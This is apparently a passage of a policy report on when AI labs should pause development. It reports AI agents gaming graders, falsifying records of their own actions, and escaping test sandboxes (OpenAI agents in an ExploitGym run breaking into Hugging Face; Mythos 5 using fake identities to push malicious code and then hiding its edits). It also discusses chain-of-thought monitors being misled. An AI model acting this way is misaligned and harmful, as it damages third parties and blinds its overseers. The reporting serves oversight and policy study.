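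People still chose the problem and how to score it, and gave each agent a vague starting direction. The problem suited automation unusually well because the agents could check their ideas against a single score as often as they liked, though some found ways to game it. Their best method also worked on new mathematics and coding tasks, where it scored 94% and 47%. But when Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance improved by half a point, which could have been chance (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). So the project shows that AI can do this kind of research on small models, but it hasn't yet shown that the results improve large ones.

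A follow-up in August 2026 came closer to that. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct faults such as deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The benchmarks covered only some kinds of fault, and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Still, a weaker model had done useful safety work on a stronger one. A halt to all automated research would stop this kind of work too, which is a reason to be careful with RSI as a trigger.

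### Choosing what to try next

An AI that could build its successor without people would need to decide which experiments are worth running. Anthropic tested this skill using records of its researchers' work with Claude from January to March 2026. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's idea better than the human's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

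For these figures, Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly, so a sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. A footnote describes a second test on 127 moments when the human's next move was already strong, in which the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If that rate applied to Mythos Preview, researchers would have to choose badly in over two-thirds of their decisions for it to beat them more than half the time overall.

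Anthropic ran the second test to check whether the judge was biased, and the low score suggests the judge did not simply prefer Claude's answers. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore some evidence that judgement is improving, although 129 moments is a small sample. Nobody acted on the suggestions, so the test can't show whether they would have worked.

The system card for Mythos Preview gives examples of the model's poor judgement. After one optimisation task, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. In a separate survey, only one of 18 staff thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic concluded in April that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones, but admitted that the basis for this was hard to explain to outsiders. Anthropic had also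 relied on staff opinion in February, when its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

### Anthropic's offer to join a pause

Anthropic concluded from this evidence that the world should have the option of a pause so that safety research and institutions could catch up, but it did not call for one in June 2026. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers, in several countries, also stopped and each could verify that the others had.

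This offer goes further than Hassabis's remark at Davos because it includes a call for verification, which the Anthropic Institute promised to help develop. But "we expect" is a forecast rather than a commitment, and the essay didn't specify what would trigger or lift the pause, or who would decide. The offer also can't take effect until someone builds the verification system. By the autumn, Amodei was arguing for a speed limit and against a pause.

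The essay cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as proof that verification is possible. But it argues that AI is harder to verify. A missile has one purpose and needs a visible launcher or silo, while the chips in a data centre can train a model one day and serve customers the next, so inspectors who find the building still don't know what the chips are doing. Anthropic thinks it would be hard even to detect a violation, which is easier than proving that there is none. The earlier arms-control systems also took decades to build, and Anthropic does not think the world has that long.

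### OpenAI's account of its own research

Three months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave similar evidence from a rival. The company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

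By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this "research output", but OpenAI measured only how long the agents ran, so a day spent on a failed idea counts as much as a day that produces a discovery. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

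OpenAI's data support Anthropic's finding that people still provide most of the direction. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention over half the time. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

The company also reported that in August it restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence of critical hacking ability. The affected research's use of computing power on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A trigger that stops work on one dangerous model may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall.

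OpenAI admits it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI) safely. Pachocki, its chief scientist, expects progress to continue into RSI if nothing changes, and thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI systems. Yet he thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He writes that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning and partly because they can do more without it. This loss of reliability is a stronger argument for a slowdown than the productivity figures, because it suggests that oversight is weakening while research speeds up.

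### Objections and replies

Many sceptics think human judgement will hold back automated research. If coding is half of a researcher's job and AI made it instant, the researcher could do the same mix of work at most twice as fast. Anthropic accepts the principle and reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. But it argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It also argues that people who only set directions can each steer far more work. Kwa adds that if other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers would have had no use for eight times as much code. Outsiders can't tell how much of the extra code was useful and how much was wasted effort.

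Computing power may be a firmer limit. OpenAI expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks ease, and Anthropic thinks a shortage of chips or electricity could stall progress, though it considers a stall unlikely. But compute is also growing fast. Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold while AI raised researchers' output 3.5 times, research would go about five times as fast, but AI's own contribution would have only just reached a factor of two. A trigger that counts only AI's contribution, as Anthropic's did in April, might not apply until long after research had become too fast to oversee comfortably.

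Other critics question Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had filed confidential paperwork for a share sale the week before, and that investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. A warning that its product may soon build itself also advertises the product. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the warning was "a genuine call to slow down", and that the code figures showed AI was helpful rather than "a great leap" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

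The share sale is a good reason to distrust figures that outsiders can't check, particularly the staff survey. It doesn't explain why Anthropic published the footnote that undercuts its own test of judgement, or why OpenAI's figures point the same way, though OpenAI also has commercial reasons to promote its agents. Giansiracusa is right that no single figure in the essay shows a great leap. The trend is more worrying, because code output per engineer rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level in about six months.

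The Internet Governance Project, a research group, rejects the idea that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system, and thinks that talk of such risks encourages governments to treat AI as a weapon. The essay's data can't settle this dispute, because they measure how much AI speeds up research, not what a self-improving system would do. Loss of control wouldn't require an all-powerful system, but it would require faults that persist or grow from model to model and that people fail to catch. A trigger based on RSI is therefore a precaution against something nobody has observed.

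Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take automated AI research seriously but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Claude's 52-fold speed-up and its weak results against researchers who had chosen well fit that pattern. Anthropic partly agrees, noting that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Slow adoption would give hospitals, employers and governments time to adjust to better AI. It would offer less protection if a dangerous model escaped from the company building it, because the model could do harm before anyone adopted it.

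## Escapes from test environments and the training pauses of summer 2026

About a month after Anthropic published its essay, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into another company's computers. Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) soon disclosed cases of their own, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training. These pauses are the best evidence so far of how well an incident works as a trigger for pausing.

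### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an AI agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to see the models' full ability. It relied on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Some tasks were impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this.

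On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages for other agents through a shared internal service for installing software. Agents then exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet and looked for help on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

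Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. A security alert had gone off the day before, and by then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents in training runs had been leaving one another notes since May, and late that month an internal team noticed the notes and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the software service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents were accessing the internet again.

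### What Anthropic and Meta disclosed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by the next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, Claude did have access and could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

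Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and took credentials and several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of these was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get into more of the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

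In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. DHInsights reports that Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was testing had got into another company's systems. OpenAI also reported that its models had broken into a real website while Irregular was testing them (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

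### Replaying the British incident

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to see what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour it had stopped every run. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

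In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

At first, AISI could not tell whether the model had understood that it was dealing with real people. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran Mythos 5 and other companies' models through it. They compared each model's actions during the task with its answer when asked directly what was in scope.

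Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. In its written reasoning, it often concluded for invalid reasons that the people were simulated. Other companies' models showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

These results suggest that Mythos 5 didn't attack only because it was mistaken about its surroundings, so clearer instructions might not have been enough to prevent the attack. The experiment's main weakness is that the replay really was a simulation, so a model that decided the people were fake was right, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting harmful behaviour as important evidence, which is sensible because in July the same kind of reasoning came before attacks on real people.

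Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own incidents. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it revised this in September after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Some of Anthropic's new chain-of-thought monitors would also have missed the attack, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. This is a serious problem for chain-of-thought monitoring, since a model can mislead the monitors without hiding its reasoning.

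In Anthropic's simulated version of the attack, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI also found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model it tested, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because they were trained better or because they recognized the test. If they recognized the test, a pause that ends when models pass such tests could end even though the models are no safer.

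### Score-seeking and hidden aims

Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They read more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and took no payment. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say they noted anything important it removed. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

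Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and some tried to falsify the records of their own actions for the same reason. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the flags were obtained, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

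Redwood Research calls this kind of behaviour score-seeking. A score-seeking model tries to get a high score from whatever grades its current task, regardless of instructions or side effects. A model with a hidden long-term goal pursues something beyond the task, such as power after its release, and may behave well in tests to get it.

If a developer adds a check that reliably catches cheating, a score-seeking model would stop cheating wherever the check applies, because cheating would no longer raise its score. A model with a hidden aim might never have cheated, because a clean record makes it more likely to be released. The developer could run the same tests on that model for years without learning anything about what it would do later.

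Hidden aims and score-seeking therefore support different kinds of pause. If models have hidden aims that tests can't reveal, a pause would have to last until researchers can detect those aims or prevent them from forming, which could take decades. Yudkowsky's case for an indefinite halt relies on such a danger. But score-seeking shows up in training and testing, so developers can study it and correct some of its causes. It supports a shorter pause to repair faulty training tasks and improve monitoring.

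An Anthropic experiment suggests that such repairs would help. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside companies and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

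Score-seeking can still do a lot of damage, as Hugging Face discovered. A more capable model might also cheat in ways that people and monitors miss, leaving developers with fewer warnings to act on.

The label also doesn't fit everything the agents did. Some volunteered to ruin their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an agent interested only in its own score would not do. OpenAI found that others stopped reasoning about their tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. These actions show that a group of agents can drift towards gaining power even if none of them started with that goal. They are not evidence of a long-term plan, because the aims arose during the attack and were in plain view. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

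### What the two companies paused

The break-in was one of OpenAI's two reasons for slowing down. The other was Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

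OpenAI acted before it was sure, and so treated a lack of evidence of safety as a trigger. Some safety experts still thought it acted late. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that they had taken the Hugging Face attack itself as a sign of Critical ability.

These are the main activities that each company stopped:

| Activity | Reason for stopping | How long it stopped | Conditions for resuming |
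|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face attack | Varied; some resumed fairly quickly | Stronger isolation, approved one workload at a time |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack and the evidence about Astra | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, after smaller runs to study the models' behaviour |
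| OpenAI: Astra and hacking-related work below the new security standard | Finding of 7 August | Varied; much of it was still on hold on 18 August | The strictest isolation, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | July incidents | Resumed by 31 August | Testers' agreement to rules on isolation, instructions and live monitoring |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | July incidents | Several weeks; a few were still on hold on 31 August | An automatic system to detect escape attempts; manual review for some tasks |

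OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring in the most detail. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI calculates that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

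Anthropic had already slowed down twice that year without a known breach to prompt it. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. It had also been adding training tasks faster than it could check them, and had accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, though it did not prevent the ones in July.

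### What ended the pauses

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its release models after two weeks, at a smaller scale and under stricter controls. It did not publish a test that the models had to pass before training resumed.

OpenAI had set a higher standard for its largest run. On 26 August it wrote that the run was still on hold while staff validated the safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. The run restarted two days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, said the new safety and security requirements were in place.

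The test results in that post are for Astra. On a set of tests based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. These results are relevant because OpenAI had been holding back large training runs for future versions of Astra, but they can't show how a model will behave after much more training. OpenAI's investigation found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that helped to produce the model behind the July attack.

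On 8 September OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). Because the dates match, this was very likely the run that had been on hold, although OpenAI did not explicitly connect the two announcements. If so, the pause ended when OpenAI began training its most powerful model yet, and the published evidence was about that model's predecessor.

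OpenAI had by then confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, and the model was public by 9 September, less than five weeks after the first warning. Under its framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development until it worked out what safeguards a Critical model needed. In practice, it continued the Astra work that already met the new security standard, which it had set itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company was also rewriting the framework, now that models were reaching its highest thresholds.

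Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning once it had installed the new detection system. It told Axios that it had paused the training to allow time to install the system and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Both measures concern the training environment rather than the model's own behaviour. Anthropic published its assessment of that behaviour on 9 September, after most of the training had resumed, and the assessment was more worrying than the company's first account.

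Nobody outside the companies decided whether the conditions for resuming had been met. METR and Redwood Research published their findings two days before OpenAI restarted its largest run, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and planned fixes from the review. In September, METR's review of the Anthropic incidents had only just been arranged.

### Incidents as a trigger

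OpenAI reported that pausing was very expensive and delayed its research. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may have been the first time a leading company publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. The pauses are evidence against the claim that race dynamics make any unilateral pause impossible. But each lasted only weeks, and other work continued. OpenAI's figures show that researchers who lost access to Astra made up for most of the loss by using other models.

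*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses as a first step but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. The alert of 27 June supports his view. A fixed rule to stop any test whose agents were communicating without permission would have halted that run two weeks before the break-in. Instead, on-call staff had to decide without such a rule, and they did not see how serious the activity was. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit works more like a fixed trigger, and it causes little disruption because it stops only the suspicious activity.

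A company-wide pause needs a higher threshold. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. If each case had triggered a two-week pause at the company responsible, the pauses would have totaled 88 weeks.

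A threshold based on how much harm an incident causes would depend partly on luck. AISI's incident involved some of the most deceptive behaviour of the summer, but it did no known harm because a maintainer was suspicious of the code. A rule based on what a model tries to do would cover such near misses. However, someone would have to judge how serious the attempt was, and companies could disagree about that as they do about capability thresholds.

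Any such rule also depends on someone noticing the incident. Anthropic's January case went undetected for about seven months. In a letter to the company about its other incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic searched for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed its own breach. If each discovery automatically stopped training, companies would have a reason to search less carefully or to describe what they found as minor. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. That would make it harder to play down a known incident, but finding unknown ones would also require regular outside checks of the companies' test records.

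## What lab employees have asked for

Outsiders learned of the July break-in only when Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it, although OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May. Employees are often the first who could tell that the condition for a pause has been met, but they may not be free to say so. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees asked for that freedom in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full.

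### The right to warn

Eleven of the 13 signers worked or had worked at OpenAI. The signers asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that stopped people from criticising them over risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after those channels failed, but did not ask any company to pause. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them too little protection, because those laws cover illegal conduct and many of the dangers they worried about were not illegal.

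The letter came shortly after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

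Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that the group gave few details. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI. His only specific complaint in a newspaper article about the letter was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Fear of breaking confidentiality, which was part of what the signers wanted to change, could explain why they gave outsiders little to check.

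### The statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a much more widely supported statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that this created "a real risk" that AI's capabilities would grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They argued that society might need to buy time, but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the means to slow frontier AI development as a whole. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" to slow it.

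The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also didn't say how fast automated research would have to become before a slowdown was necessary, who would decide, or what would end it. Anthropic had written the month before that a credible pause needs all three. The government could grant the whole request by funding verification research and starting talks with other countries, without any company slowing down.

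The number of signers grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,224 on the second, according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026), and to 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of *Pacing the Frontier* on the day it appeared, with these totals:

| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Approximate share of staff |
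|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |
| Other companies | 18 | No estimate |

The shares come from a slightly later count that thezvi quotes, and use staff numbers from LinkedIn. Google's figure is a share of Google DeepMind's staff, but some signers worked elsewhere in Google, so the true share is lower. Of the 1,134 signers, 267 kept their names off the public list.

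Senior staff were much more likely to sign than these percentages suggest. Signers included Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Sutskever also signed, as did Leike, who by then worked at Anthropic. Meta's leadership was divided. On the day its chief scientist signed, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

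Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI had used almost the same words more than three years earlier, in February 2023, and didn't say either time how anyone would recognise that point.

Axios reports that Sam Altman told journalists OpenAI had also helped shape the statement's language. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) adds that he wanted the government, not any one company, to control both the tools and the decision to use them. His involvement may help explain why the signers asked for nothing that would bind their employers immediately, though it doesn't make the request a bad one.

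Nate Soares of MIRI went through the statement clause by clause and called it "decent by the standards of 2024". He objected most to its vagueness. A reader could take "emerging risks" to mean that models sometimes escape from tests, while a signer could mean that AI might wipe out humanity. He would have preferred the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. thezvi agreed that this was more accurate, but thought many fewer people would have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it.

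### From an option to a necessity

The personal comments show that the vague wording covered a range of views. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge about the possible need" for coordination. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

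Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some comments in akrolsmir's copy fit this. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google expected pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one governments improvised in a crisis. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted more of the research to be on safety, not less research overall.

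David Clyde, who works on pre-training at OpenAI, feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". So at least a few of the signers were close to PauseAI's position, though others would have refused to sign anything PauseAI wrote.

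Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, said the most about a trigger. She called pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary. If it became necessary, she wanted the decision to rest on rigorous measurements of risk, and she warned against arbitrary thresholds that would miss the real danger and hold back innovation. The dispute over whether Anthropic had doubled the rate of AI progress shows how hard such measurements are to make. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wasn't sure that automated research was the right thing to pace, or the only thing.

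Only 70 people, about 6% of the signers, had left comments on the first day, and they may have had stronger views than the rest. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many employees want governments to prepare for a slowdown, but they can't show how many would support starting one, or on what evidence.

Even without an agreed trigger, the signatures could make a slowdown more likely. In the two-lab game with a shared danger, a lab should pause if it thinks its rival is likely enough to pause too. A lab that learns that hundreds of its rival's staff, including the chief scientist, want the means to slow down should think a pause by that rival more likely. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped for the same effect between the United States and China. But the four companies with the most signers are all American, so American labs learned much more from the statement about one another than about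 their Chinese competitors.

### Confidence in monitoring

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement and also proposed a different trigger in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September. He wrote that "scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety". Under this rule, a developer would have to slow down once it could no longer tell whether its models were safe, even if research was not speeding up and nothing had gone wrong. This is a version of the trigger based on missing evidence of safety, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

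Pachocki urged caution about two ways developers now train models to behave well. The first is to reward good behaviour directly, but the lesson may not carry over to situations that training did not cover. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents still avoided tricking people into helping them but ignored other limits. The second is to build on the good behaviour in the text a model learns from, but later training on very hard goals can teach the model to bend its principles to suit the goal. Since neither method is reliable, and researchers have no good theory of how a model will behave in new situations, he argued that checking the results may matter even more than improving the methods.

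OpenAI's main way of checking is chain-of-thought monitoring. If training rewards only the final result and not the written reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of that reasoning. OpenAI therefore tried not to train on the reasoning, and hid it from customers partly to avoid pressure to make it look better.

Pachocki reported that OpenAI's tests showed this method becoming less dependable. He blamed models' growing ability to manipulate their reasoning and to manage without writing it down, as well as the way they now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so the pressure to look good can spread to the reasoning.

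That pressure would make a count of a model's bad thoughts a dangerous trigger for a pause. A company could lower the count, and even end a pause, by training the model not to express them.

A better trigger would be based on how much sabotage a company's monitors miss. Suppose a company instructs a model to sabotage 100 tasks secretly, and its monitors catch 95 attempts. If they catch only 80 of the next model's attempts, a rule that requires 90 would stop further scaling until the company had repaired the monitoring. The same test would show when the pause could end. Its weakness is that sabotage on request may be easier to spot than sabotage a model chooses itself. Being able to read a model's reasoning is also not enough if the monitor takes it at face value, as some of Anthropic's monitors did with Mythos 5.

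Pachocki did not set a figure like this. He wanted governments to turn the companies' frontier safety frameworks into widely required standards for continuing development. Auditors, national agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Until those standards existed, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He was also hopeful that researchers could restore some of the lost visibility, for example by combining a model's written reasoning with direct readings of its internal activity.

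He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This is a firmer offer than the July statement, but "as needed" lets OpenAI decide for itself when its confidence is too low. The promise to pause "when necessary", which SaferAI's researchers marked down, has the same defect. Two days after the essay appeared, the company told reporters it had already begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

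### Coxon's resignation

Within two days of Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pre-training researcher who had signed the July statement, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but carried on because they trusted their rivals even less.

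Coxon did not name a trigger. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" and argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. He feared it would have to later, because companies under pressure to race start to skip oversight steps.

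Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to find one. Three years earlier, he had argued that responsible scaling policies were "pauses done right" because they tied further development to evidence of safety, which by his own account Anthropic now had no plan to produce for the most dangerous systems.

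Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior staff tend to worry about this more than junior staff do. In his view, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors stop the companies from halting, even though their methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, a third safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

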